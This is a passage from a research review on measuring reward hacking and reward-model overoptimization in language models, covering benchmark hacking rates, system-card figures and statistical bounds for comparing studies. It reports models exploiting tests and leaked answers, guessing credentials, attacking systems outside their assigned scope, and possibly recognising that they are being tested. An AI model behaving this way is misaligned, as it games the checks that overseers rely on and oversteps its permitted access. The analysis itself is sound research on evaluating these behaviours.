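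The stated sample size does not explain V3's published hacking rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for the benchmark's four task families. With about 70 observations per family, a single hack would give a rate of 1.4%. Publishing the raw counts would resolve the discrepancy.

### Prompts and scaffolds

A warning in the prompt can change a hacking rate more than a change of model. On Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, the researchers tried four warnings of increasing detail:

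| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any unintended way of solving the task | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Do not read the folder (named explicitly) | 0% | 16.3% |

The two models are 13 percentage points apart without a warning and 44 points apart with the general warning. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because a developer who knew about a specific flaw could fix it.

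BaitBench's warning also affected models differently. It reduced GPT-5.4's hacking rate from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Even for one model, the effect can depend on the task. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists results for Claude Opus 4.6 on two kinds of impossible task. An instruction not to hack lowered its rate from 45.0% to 37.5% in coding but raised it from 24.0% to 31.6% in tasks that use a graphical interface. Readers therefore can't correct for a difference in prompts by subtracting a fixed amount.

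The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop, could also affect hacking rates. BaitBench and Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench run several models in their developers' own scaffolds, so their rates describe combinations of model and scaffold. Prasad and colleagues reran two models in a shared scaffold to test its effect. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%. Neither change was statistically significant, but with only about 100 matched runs per model, the test could have missed an effect of several points.

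### Who decides

Model judges can assess exploits that no one anticipated, but they disagree most on ambiguous cases. The two BaitBench judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on 93.6% of runs overall. On the coin-flip task, one flagged hacking in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%, so the choice of judge nearly doubled the rate. A third judge, from a model family not among the agents, gave an overall hacking rate of 59.5%, close to the original 57.1%.

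The judges also saw each solution's score on the hidden test set. This makes their verdicts more accurate, but the large gap between public and hidden scores in hacked runs therefore does not independently confirm those verdicts.

Thaman used fixed rules to search the logs for events such as reading a protected file, then checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained a hack. This check is good evidence for a rate of 13.9% but weak evidence for V3's rate of 0.6%. With no misses in 50 runs, the share of unflagged runs containing a hack could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. If even 1% of V3's unflagged runs contained a hack, its true rate would be more than double the published one. The true rate could also be lower than published, since all three false alarms involved leaked information,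 the main type of exploit recorded for V3.

A built-in detector, like the one that monitors the planted Terminal Bench files, settles whether an agent opened a file, but not why the agent opened it or whether the contents affected the solution. A planted exploit can also fail as a test if the model recognizes that it was planted.

### Rates in system cards

Laboratories report hacking rates in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, appeared on September 1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on September 3. Each contains a rate of about 0.06%, but the figures measure different things.

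Anthropic's figure is the share of training episodes, in a large family of coding environments, in which Mythos 5.1 cheated and was rewarded for it. A Claude model judged the episodes. OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and its figure is the share in which a monitor found seriously misaligned behavior of any kind. That includes reward hacking, but also other categories, such as deleting data without permission.

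Both figures also depend on the threshold for what counts. Anthropic's judge found attempts to cheat, successful or not, in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model compared on a shared set of environments, with Mythos 5.1 the lowest. That is hundreds of times the rate of rewarded cheating. In OpenAI's simulation, the monitor found less serious problems in another 13.62% of Astra's tasks. Either model could therefore look almost perfectly behaved or frequently misaligned, depending on which number a reader quotes.

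Hacking rates also vary with the environment. On new computer-use tasks, Anthropic measured a hacking rate of around 15% for Mythos 5.1. When a task showed a login screen but provided no credentials, the model tried to guess them every time. Anthropic traced this behavior to training environments that had accidentally rewarded it.

OpenAI planted an exploit in the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark of offensive cybersecurity, by placing a second copy of the answer in a system outside the assigned target. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the off-limits system in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% and 0% for what appears to be the same test. It does not state the reasoning effort, and a different setting may explain the lower figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

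*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions this result because Astra may have known it was being tested. OpenAI's data give the objection some support. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the ExploitGym test, however, Astra mostly speculated about whether the task was impossible, while GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about the trap.

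The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra show that a near-zero reward hacking rate can depend heavily on the instructions. The institute simulated difficult cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out.

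None of these rates comes from a test that both laboratories used to measure hacking. ExploitGym comes closest, but Anthropic uses it to measure cybersecurity skill, and OpenAI's version adds the planted answers. Missing details can also make comparisons harder. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who say the Astra card does not always explain its evaluations properly. They found that, for one hallucination test, it omits even the number of test items.

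### Comparisons that hold

Hacking rates can be used to compare two models when the tasks, prompt, scaffold, detector and denominator are the same. The comparison of DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero meets this standard and shows that R1-Zero hacks more on these tasks. It does not show that reinforcement learning alone is the reason, because the rest of their post-training also differed. OpenAI's simulation comes close, since both models continued the same 54,218 conversations, but their system prompts differed. Anthropic warns that its models were trained on different mixes of environments and compares attempt rates only on shared environments.

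Comparisons of one model under different prompts are also valid within a benchmark. Comparing BaitBench's 57.1% with TextArena's 17.2%, or one laboratory's 0.06% with the other's rate, does not show which models hack more. The order of models is safer to compare across benchmarks than the percentages, but the reversals on BaitBench, TextArena and ImpossibleBench show that even the order may apply to only one kind of exploit.

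Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, argue against pooling different mechanisms, such as exploiting visible tests and tampering with the scoring environment, into one rate. They recommend that a defensible report state:

- the unit of analysis, such as a run, a task or a series of games
- whether the agent had an opportunity to inspect the tests or scoring code
- the number of independent runs
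- the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit
- whether the behavior persists when the loophole is closed

To separate flaws in one environment from a more general tendency to look for shortcuts, Thaman restricted access to files, checked intermediate steps and protected the scoring code. The average hacking rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Most of the measured hacking therefore depended on loopholes that the designers could close. The 6.5% starting rate is higher than the 4.6% average of the 13 rates in the main comparison, so the two figures probably cover different mixes of tasks.

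## Which quantities can be compared, and how to report them

Different benchmarks rarely share enough conditions for their hacking rates to be compared directly. Overoptimization curves are easier to compare, because several quantities stay the same when a study changes the scale of its gold scores. The table lists six of them.

| Quantity | Unaffected by | Still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| KL distance, with a named estimator | Every choice about how to scale the plotted scores | Estimator, response length, prompts, sampling settings, reference policy |
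| Gold gain in within-prompt standard deviations | Shifting or rescaling the gold scores | Gold standard, nonlinear changes to its scores, prompts, temperature |
| Win rate against the reference policy | Any change that keeps the order of scores within each prompt | Judge, treatment of ties, reference policy, prompts |
| KL distance at the peak | Shifting or rescaling the gold scores | Optimization method, everything that affects KL, noise around a flat peak |
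| Loss after the peak, as a share of the peak gain | Shifting or rescaling the gold scores | Where the run ends, noise when the peak gain is small |
| Rank correlation of proxy and gold scores within prompts | Any change that keeps the order of either score | Which responses the researchers rank |

### Distance, gain and win rate

Reporting KL distance clearly mainly requires naming the estimator, stating whether it sums or averages over tokens, and giving the standard error. For best-of-n, the number of samples is more exact than the KL distance, because the usual formula gives only an upper bound on that distance.

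The gold gain requires several scored reference responses for each prompt. In within-prompt standard deviations, it is

Δ = (mean gold score of optimized policy − mean gold score of reference policy) / s

where s is the square root of the average within-prompt variance of the reference scores. Researchers could instead divide each prompt's gain by that prompt's own standard deviation and then average. This fails if all the reference responses to a prompt have the same score. It also overstates the gain when there are few reference responses, because some of the estimated deviations are far too small. With normally distributed scores, the average inflation is 38% for 4 reference responses per prompt and 5% for 16.

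Even a well-estimated standard deviation depends on the prompts and the sampling temperature. If a lower temperature reduces the within-prompt standard deviation from 2.0 to 1.6, a raw gain of 3.0 equals 1.9 standard deviations instead of 1.5.

Beirami and colleagues calculate the win rate by counting 1 when the optimized policy's response scores higher than the reference policy's, and ½ when they tie. They show that this win rate equals the average percentile of the optimized responses among the reference responses. Researchers can therefore score 100 reference responses per prompt once and reuse the scores to compute the win rate of every policy on the curve.

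If the gold scores of both policies are normally distributed with equal spread, the gain determines the win rate:

win rate = Φ(Δ/√2)

Here Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. A gain of 0.5 deviations means a win rate of 64%, a gain of 1 means 76%, and a gain of 2 means 92%. Raising the gain from 3 to 3.5 deviations adds only one percentage point, so a win rate barely separates two very strong policies.

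The conversion is only approximate when the scores being compared have different spreads. Best-of-100 selection with a perfect proxy raises the score by 2.5 standard deviations, which the formula converts to a 96% win rate, but the true win rate is 99%. The error arises because selection narrows the spread of the scores to about 0.43 of the original, and replacing √2 with √(1 + 0.43²) corrects it. The conversion is also inaccurate when gains vary between prompts. Gains of 0 and 2 on two prompts average 1, which converts to a 76% win rate, but the average win rate is 71%.

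How a study counts ties can change its win rate more than a new optimization method would. Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer half the time and a bad answer the other half, while the optimized policy always gives the good one. Half the comparisons are then ties. The win rate is 75% if each tie counts as half a win, 50% if ties count as losses, and 100% if the researchers drop them.

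The judge may also favor answers for their length instead of their quality. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested a small reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect math solutions. It preferred the correct solution in 95.1% of pairs when the correct solutions were short ones written by humans. When GPT-4o rewrote those solutions at greater length, the figure fell to 20.2%. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to a bias toward short answers. Reporting both policies' mean response length next to the win rate would help readers notice such a bias.

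### Limits that expose errors

Best-of-n has a simple upper limit. Drawing n responses for the optimized policy and one for its opponent gives n + 1 independent samples from the same reference policy. The best of them is equally likely to be any one, so

win rate of best-of-n ≤ n/(n + 1)

Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n has a win rate of at most n/(n+1) against the policy that supplied the samples when the judge uses the same scores as the selection. A judge with any other consistent ranking cannot give a higher win rate, because the selected response is at best that judge's favorite among the n. Best-of-4 therefore cannot exceed 80%, and best-of-64 cannot exceed 98.5%. A higher figure suggests that the study used a different opponent or different sampling settings, or dropped ties.

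Repeated responses create ties and lower the proxy's win rate. Beirami and colleagues prove that the reduction is at most (n − 1)c/2, where c is the chance that two reference responses to a prompt are identical. For best-of-64, the reduction stays below one percentage point if c is below about 1 in 3,150. This condition is much weaker than the one that makes the KL formula accurate.

Inverting the limit shows how much of the selection effort improved results according to the judge. A perfect selector would reach a win rate of W with W/(1 − W) samples. When Eisenstein and colleagues chose from 64 summaries, their best ensemble had a win rate of 90%, which a selector that was perfect by their judge's standard would reach with 9 samples. The single models had a win rate of 85.3%, equivalent to about 6 samples. Errors by the judge also lower these numbers, so they probably understate the real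 improvement.

Another limit links the gold gain to KL distance. For any positive number t, an inequality from information theory gives

t · gain ≤ KL + log(mean of e^(t(r − m)))

where r is the gold score, m is its mean under the reference policy, and the mean on the right also uses the reference policy. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, the logarithm equals t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

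gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, which gives

gain ≤ σ√(2·KL)

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves this limit for all *sub-Gaussian* scores, meaning those whose centered moment generating function has a logarithm of at most t²σ²/2 for every t. Mroueh emphasizes that a better optimization algorithm cannot overcome the limit. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) develops related bounds for soft best-of-n, including one on the gain in true reward when samples are selected using a proxy reward.

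At 2 nats, the limit is 2 within-prompt deviations. A reported gain of 3 would require at least 4.5 nats, so one of three things is probably wrong or unusual:

- The unit is too small, perhaps because the study divided by the standard deviation of an average instead of single responses.
- The KL distance is too low, perhaps because it is a per-token average or comes from a noisy estimator.
- The gold scores have a heavier tail than a normal distribution.

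For best-of-n, the usual KL formula cannot be the cause, because it never understates the distance.

A large gain can be legitimate if the reference scores have a heavy tail. If they followed an exponential distribution, a gain of 3 standard deviations would need only 1.6 nats of KL. For tails of roughly this kind, Mroueh adds a term proportional to KL to the limit on the gain. With the still heavier tails that Kwa and colleagues studied, there may be no limit. Researchers can check for such tails with normal probability plots and the Hill estimator, as Kwa and colleagues did. The Hill estimator uses the largest scores to estimate how slowly a tail shrinks, and it settles on a steady value if the tail is heavy.

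Gains in pass/fail scores can also exceed the limit, because the σ in Mroueh's theorem can be much larger than the standard deviation for these scores. If 1% of reference responses pass and every optimized response does, the gain is 9.9 standard deviations at 4.6 nats, but the limit for normally distributed scores is 3.0. Studies that use a program as the gold standard should report pass rates rather than gains in standard deviations.

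The check detects errors in only one direction. Dividing by a pooled standard deviation understates the gain, and the squared estimator overestimates large KL distances, so the check misses both mistakes.

The same limit applies to the fitted curves. Near the starting point, the best-of-n form d(α − βd) is close to αd. Because the limit is √2 · d, α can't exceed about 1.41 when gold scores are normally distributed and measured in within-prompt standard deviations. Mroueh also derives a limit on gold gain that has the same general shape as the 2022 curve: a square-root term minus a term proportional to a KL distance. This result assumes that the proxy increasingly overestimates quality as the policy drifts, so it restates the cause of the decline more than it explains it.

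The amount of preference data sets a further limit. Aouad and colleagues model the gold scores of all possible responses as independent normal draws. In that model, a policy trained on M preference pairs can gain at most

σ√(2 · min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Even with p = 1, 600 pairs support a gain of at most 3.8 deviations, whatever the KL distance. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so this limit is less useful than the KL limit for checking published numbers.

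Applying Mroueh's inequality to percentiles gives a check that works for any tail:

win rate ≤ 50% + √(KL/6)

The limit on the win rate is 79% at 0.5 nats, 91% at 1 nat and 100% at 1.5 nats. Real policies can come close to the best possible trade-off. A 90% win rate needs at least 1.30 nats, and best-of-9 reaches it at 1.31 nats if the proxy is perfect and no responses repeat. Rewind-and-repeat needs 1.61 nats. A reinforcement learning policy that reaches the same win rate at 10 nats has moved mostly in ways that do not help it win.

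### Peaks and losses

The KL distance at the peak is hard to measure because most curves are flat near the top. With the best-of-n form, any point where d, the square root of the KL distance, is within 10% of its value at the peak has at least 99% of the peak gain. For a peak at 4 nats, that covers distances from 3.2 to 4.8 nats, or values of n from about 68 to 343. If the peak gain is 1 standard deviation of the scores, detecting a 1% difference requires a standard error of around 0.005 standard deviations, which takes about 40,000 independently scored responses per point. Averaging over many subsets of one large pool, as Gao and colleagues did, requires fewer responses.

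A range is therefore more informative than a single location. Researchers could report all the KL distances at which the gold gain is within one standard error of its maximum. If gold reward is still rising when a run ends at 8 nats, the correct entry is "above 8 nats".

Picking the highest measured point also exaggerates the peak gain, since that point may be highest partly by luck. If ten points had the same true gain and independent errors, the highest would be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. Aouad and colleagues take the observed maximum over their values of n. The exaggeration is probably smaller in their case, because their points share one pool of responses and the errors therefore tend to be correlated. Choosing the peak on half the prompts and measuring the gain on the other half removes the exaggeration.

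The loss after the peak is

loss share = (peak gain − final gain) / peak gain

It is 0% if gold reward has not fallen, 100% if the policy is back at the reference policy's level, and above 100% if the policy is now worse than when it started. The measure depends heavily on how far past the peak the run continues:

| Final KL as a multiple of peak KL | Loss share, best-of-n form | Loss share, reinforcement learning form |
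|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 17% | 8% |
| 4 | 100% | 39% |

A loss share reported without the two KL distances is therefore weak evidence about the proxy. The share is also unstable when the peak gain is close to zero. Wahi notes that gold reward can decline from the start, in which case there is no peak gain to divide by. Gold reward can also fall before it rises, and reporting only the peak and endpoint would leave out the dip.

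*Normalized drop height*, from *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measures the same decline with the true reward J expressed as a share of its possible range:

drop height = (highest J at any optimization pressure) − (J at full pressure)

The published formula has the two terms in the opposite order, so every drop comes out negative, but the paper counts values above zero as drops. Optimization pressure is e^(−a), where a is the strength of a regularization term that makes the policy more random. Full pressure means no regularization, which gives every run the same natural endpoint, and language model studies have no such endpoint.

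Drop height measures how far the true reward falls from its peak, and loss share divides that fall by the gain from start to peak, so the two can give different impressions of the same decline. If the true reward starts at 0.5, peaks at 0.9 and ends at 0.7, the drop height is 0.2 and the loss share is 50%. If it starts at 0.85 instead, the drop height is still 0.2, but the loss share is 400%.

The paper found a drop in 19.3% of its experiments, which produced 30,400 data points in small simulated environments. That percentage is not an estimate of how common overoptimization is elsewhere. The researchers made the proxies by blending the true reward with a random one in varying proportions, and a different set of proportions would probably change the percentage.

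### Agreement between proxy and gold

Rank correlation measures how similarly the proxy and gold standard order the responses to a prompt. Researchers should compute it separately for each prompt and then average the results, so that differences between prompts do not affect it. Many papers instead report how often the proxy and gold standard prefer the same response in a pair. If scores are normally distributed, these measures can be converted into one another. For example, agreement on 70% of pairs corresponds to a Kendall rank correlation of 0.40, a Spearman rank correlation of 0.57 and an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of 0.59.

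The ordinary correlation also predicts the gold gain. If proxy and gold scores are jointly normal within each prompt, then with both gains in within-prompt deviations,

gold gain = correlation × proxy gain

Best-of-64 raises the proxy score by 2.3 standard deviations, so if the proxy and gold scores have a correlation of 0.59, the expected gold gain is about 1.4. If the measured gain is only 0.9, ordinary noise in the proxy does not explain the 0.5 shortfall. A likely reason is that the proxy is less accurate for the high-scoring responses that optimization selects.

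A drop in correlation during optimization is weaker evidence of the same problem. Best-of-64 responses all have high proxy scores, and a proxy ranks responses less reliably within such a narrow range, even if it is just as accurate. In the example, the correlation among these responses would be about 0.31, down from 0.59, with no change in the proxy's errors.

Agreement also depends on which model wrote the responses. Kim and colleagues compared 14 reward models on several sets of correct and incorrect math solutions. When humans wrote the correct solutions and an unaligned version of GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 97.8% and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 66.4%. When GPT-4o rewrote the correct solutions and a mix of models wrote the incorrect ones, the Skywork model scored 68.9% and the Qwen model scored 88.9%. For comparisons between studies, the most relevant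 responses are samples from the reference policy, because optimization starts there.

### The degree of overoptimization

Kim and colleagues combine the proxy and gold curves into one number, the *degree of overoptimization* γ. They fit the best-of-n form to both scores, giving a gold curve f and a proxy curve g, and compute

γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx

where x is the square root of the KL distance and k marks the end of the measured range. γ is zero when the curves coincide and grows with the area between them.

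Despite its name, γ can be large when the gold score has not declined. If the proxy is exactly twice the gold reward, γ is 1, even though optimizing this proxy is safe. The two scores therefore need a common scale. γ also depends on the range of n. In the earlier example, where the gold curve has α = 1 and β = 0.25 and the proxy's gain equals d, γ is 0.42 if the study stops at n = 64, before the gold peak, and 0.68 if it continues to n = 1,024.

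Kim and colleagues measured γ on 500 math problems with n = 1,024 and two policies. They used two gold standards, the reward model Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and the correctness of the final answer.

| Reward model used as proxy | Policy | γ, reward model as gold | γ, correct answers as gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen2.5-7B | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | 0 | 0.416 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0 | 0.435 |
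| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | 0.307 | 0.457 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.198 | 0.349 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | 0.663 | 0.752 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.427 | 0.736 |

The gold reward model has a γ of zero against itself by definition, but more than 0.4 against correct answers. When this model was the gold standard, all 13 other proxies had a lower γ with the Llama policy than with the Mistral policy. γ therefore depends on the proxy, policy and gold standard, and is not a fixed property of a reward model.

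Within this study, reward models with a lower γ still generally led to better results on math problems, and γ explained more than 70% of the variation in results after PPO. However, with the Llama policy and correct answers as gold, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM chose a correct answer from 64 candidates less often than Skywork-o1-Open-PRM (52.8% versus 55.0%), despite its lower γ.

Measuring γ for one reward model took more than 500,000 generated answers, so Kim and colleagues looked for less demanding tests that predict it. The tests that predicted γ best were not the best predictors of PPO results. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend γ as a tool for checking benchmarks and warn against making it the target.

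### Two studies that only seem to disagree

Two invented studies show how the conversions work. Study A uses best-of-n and plots raw gold scores, which rise from 2.0 to 5.0 at n = 128 and fall to 4.6 at n = 4,096. Its abstract reports a 150% improvement followed by a clear decline. Study B uses PPO and plots pooled z-scores, which rise from 0 to 0.75 and then fall to 0.65. It reports a modest improvement and almost no overoptimization, even at a plotted KL distance of 144.

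| Quantity | A, as published | B, as published | A, converted | B, converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak gold gain | 3.0 points | 0.75 pooled deviations | 1.5 within-prompt deviations | 1.5 within-prompt deviations |
| Loss after the peak | 0.4 points | 0.10 pooled deviations | 13% of peak gain | 13% of peak gain |
| KL at the peak | 3.9 | 60 | 3.9 nats | 10 nats |
| KL at the end | 7.3 | 144 | 7.3 nats | 16 nats |
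| Win rate at the peak | 86% against its reference policy | 64% against another model | 86% against its reference policy | 86% against its reference policy |

Study A's within-prompt standard deviation is 2.0 points, so its gain of 3.0 points is 1.5 within-prompt standard deviations. Study B's scores have three times as much variance between prompts as within them, as in the earlier example, so its total standard deviation is twice its within-prompt standard deviation. Its gain of 0.75 total standard deviations is therefore also 1.5 within-prompt standard deviations.

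Study B used the squared estimator on whole responses. Under the earlier formula for normal log-ratios, K + K²/2, the true distance is

K = √(1 + 2 × 60) − 1 = 10 nats at the peak

and the same formula converts 144 to 16 nats.

The win rates differ because the studies used different opponents. Study B also reports that its opponent beats the reference policy 76% of the time, which puts the opponent 1 deviation above that policy. B's optimized policy beats the opponent 64% of the time, which puts it another 0.5 deviations above the opponent. The total of 1.5 deviations agrees with the gold scores and implies a win rate of 86% against the reference policy.

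Both studies pass the KL check, with limits of 2.8 standard deviations at 3.9 nats and 4.5 at 10 nats. Their gains and losses now match. They still differ in where the peak occurs, but that difference is hard to interpret because the studies used different optimization methods.

The two policies may not have improved equally even though their numbers match. The gold standards may measure different qualities, which rescoring both sets of responses with the same judge would address. Also, 1.5 standard deviations is a larger improvement for a reference policy whose responses vary widely in quality. Running both methods from the same reference policy on the same prompts would address this.

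### What a paper should report

These conversions were possible only because the invented studies published their standard deviations, estimators and opponents. The converted results still need intervals. Scoring more prompts does not reduce the variation between training runs. If gains have a standard deviation of 0.2 across random seeds, the mean of five runs has a standard error of about 0.09, however many prompts the study uses. Studies should therefore compute intervals by resampling both runs and prompts. For the peak and the loss share, they should repeat the whole calculation on each resample, including the search for the peak.

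Releasing a score for every response would let readers compute most of these quantities themselves and apply a different normalization or treatment of ties. The files need not be large. Aouad and colleagues evaluated 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, which would fill about a million rows. Publishing the response texts as well would allow other researchers to score them against a new gold standard. Wahi recommends that researchers state what their independent evaluation measures instead of treating it as the truth.

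| Item | What to report | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | Exact reference policy, prompts, temperature, top-p, length limit | Judge whether two studies start from similar points |
| Proxy and gold standard | Models, training data, source of labels, any shared pretraining, what the gold standard measures | Identify errors that both scores may share |
| Optimization | Method, every n or training step evaluated, λ, form of the penalty, reward normalization | Reproduce the route to each KL distance |
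| KL distance | Estimator, sum or average over tokens, standard error; n for best-of-n | Convert the horizontal axis |
| Gold gain | Raw mean of the reference policy, raw gain, within-prompt and pooled standard deviations | Convert the vertical axis and apply the √(2·KL) check |
| Win rate | Opponent, judge, order of presentation, treatment of ties, mean response lengths | Compare with the gold gain and the n/(n + 1) limit |
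| Peak and end | KL and gold gain at both, range of distances close to the maximum, or a statement that gold reward was still rising | Compute the loss share and see how far the run went past the peak |
| Agreement | Within-prompt rank correlation on reference responses and on optimized responses | Separate ordinary noise from errors that optimization exposes |
| Uncertainty | Number of seeds, a curve for each seed, intervals that cover both runs and prompts | Tell a real difference from chance |
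| Released data | For each response: text, prompt, run, step or n, length, proxy score, gold score, log-probability under both policies | Recompute the measures or apply another gold standard |

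## Which headline findings have been reproduced

Gao and colleagues made five main claims based on their 2022 experiment: gold reward rises and then falls, simple formulas describe the curve, larger proxies and more preference data help, policy size barely matters, and a KL penalty works like stopping training early. They tested these claims in one environment with OpenAI's own models and listed confirmation in other settings as future work. They mention only in a footnote that they had seen visually similar results in WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser.

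A follow-up study can reproduce the shape of a result or its numbers. It reproduces the shape if it also finds that gold reward peaks or that larger proxies do better. Reproducing a number means getting the same coefficient or peak position within a stated margin. The fitted α and β are poor candidates for this kind of check because their unit comes from a closed gold model. The KL distance at the peak is a better one, but only if both studies use similar proxies, similar amounts of data and equally noisy labels. Coste and colleagues, whose setup is closest to the original, changed all three.

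### Gold reward rises and then falls

Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models. For best-of-n, they compared proxies of different sizes and then trained a 44-million-parameter proxy on different amounts of data, with five seeds per setting. For PPO, they again varied the amount of data, with three runs per setting. The gold scores followed the same trends as in 2022, which they take as a hint that overoptimization is a general phenomenon. They reproduced only the shape of the curves, because they compared the trends by eye and did not fit α or β.

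The decline did not appear with every proxy. Coste and colleagues also plotted five proxies separately, each trained on the same clean labels with a different random seed. Some were overoptimized, but the one with the highest validation loss was not. A study that used only one of these proxies could therefore have reported either outcome by chance.

The same pattern appears in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested three of them, direct preference optimization (DPO), IPO and SLiC, by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries at seven KL penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against human-written ones. For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL distance grew. With weak penalties, most runs did best after training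 on a quarter of the data and then got worse. DPO and SLiC gave similar curves with Gemma 2 and a dialogue dataset.

This is fairly independent evidence, since the judge had not labeled the training data. Single points on the curves are imprecise, though, because each comes from one training run evaluated on 256 prompts. With that many prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The consistency across methods and model sizes is stronger evidence than any one peak.

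*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* goes further and describes the rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n. Yet gold reward does not fall in every experiment, so the result must depend on the proxy's errors. A short calculation shows how. Let u be the share of reference responses that score below a given response on the proxy, and let g(u) be the average gold score of responses at that level. The average gold score under best-of-n is

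R(n) = ∫₀¹ g(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

Raising n moves weight toward u = 1, where the responses have the highest proxy scores. As n grows, R never falls if g never decreases, eventually falls if g slopes downward at the very top, and falls from the start if g slopes downward everywhere.

Even a very rare error can be enough. Suppose g(u) = u, except that the top 1 in 10,000 responses by proxy score have a gold score of 0. Then R(n) = n/(n + 1) · 0.9999ⁿ⁺¹.

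| n | Average gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.978 |
| 100 | 0.980 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 12,500 | 0.29 |

The peak is at n = 100, so a study that stopped at n = 64 would show only a rise. A developer who read 100 random responses would almost certainly miss the error too.

The paper's proposed remedy is *hedging*, which means optimizing less aggressively against a proxy that might be wrong. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the setting of the sampling method that maximizes gold reward.

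The evidence from people is the weakest part of the record. Coste and colleagues cite several earlier studies that observed overoptimization, including OpenAI's 2020 work on summarization, but call that evidence anecdotal.

### The fitted forms

The best evidence for the best-of-n form is still a prediction the 2022 team made before running the experiment with n = 60,000. Kim and colleagues later fitted the same form to results on math problems, but they used it to measure the area between two curves and did not test it against alternatives.

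For reinforcement learning, the main follow-up is the direct alignment study, which fitted the 2022 form, d(α − β log d), to its win rates. Here d is the square root of the KL distance. The form fit clearly better than a quadratic in KL distance, but the team notes that a quadratic in d had about the same error. The best-of-n form, d(α − βd), is such a quadratic. The win rates therefore support a curve that bends when plotted against d, but they do not show that the bend is logarithmic.

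The 2022 formula also gives a gain of zero at d = 0, but an unoptimized model already wins some comparisons with human-written summaries. The formula needs an added constant to describe these win rates near d = 0, and the paper prints it without one.

The 2022 paper makes a more specific claim about how the coefficients vary with proxy size. For best-of-n, α and β followed smooth, roughly logarithmic trends. For reinforcement learning, one value of α worked for every proxy size, so only β had to change. If these patterns held elsewhere, developers could predict a large proxy's behavior from experiments with small ones. Neither Coste and colleagues nor the direct alignment team tested whether they do.

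Researchers could test the best-of-n form on the files that Coste and colleagues published by fitting the curve to values of n up to 1,000 and predicting the gold score at 12,500. The prediction would extend d only from 2.4 to 2.9, but it would use different models, a different gold standard and noisy labels. Comparing its error with that of other two-parameter curves would show whether the form has any advantage.

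### Larger proxies and more data

Coste and colleagues reproduced the benefit of larger proxies while holding the policy, the gold model and the 46,000 training pairs fixed. They also reproduced the benefit of more data while holding proxy size fixed.

Gao and colleagues ruled out too few training steps as the explanation for why small datasets produce worse proxies. Training on the same pairs four times instead of once did not change the gold score, while using four times as many pairs improved it substantially.

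They also suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and training data, and found weak evidence for this. Of the five separately plotted proxies, only the one with the highest validation loss held up, which counts against using validation loss to predict robustness among similar models. In the direct alignment study, accuracy on preference pairs similarly had no visible relationship with final win rate among models of the same size.

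How much more data helps is a harder question. In the 2022 experiment, α and β did not follow clean trends as the dataset grew. Aouad and colleagues looked at the height of the peak instead. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold gain that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. They then fitted

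peak gain = a + b · f(M)

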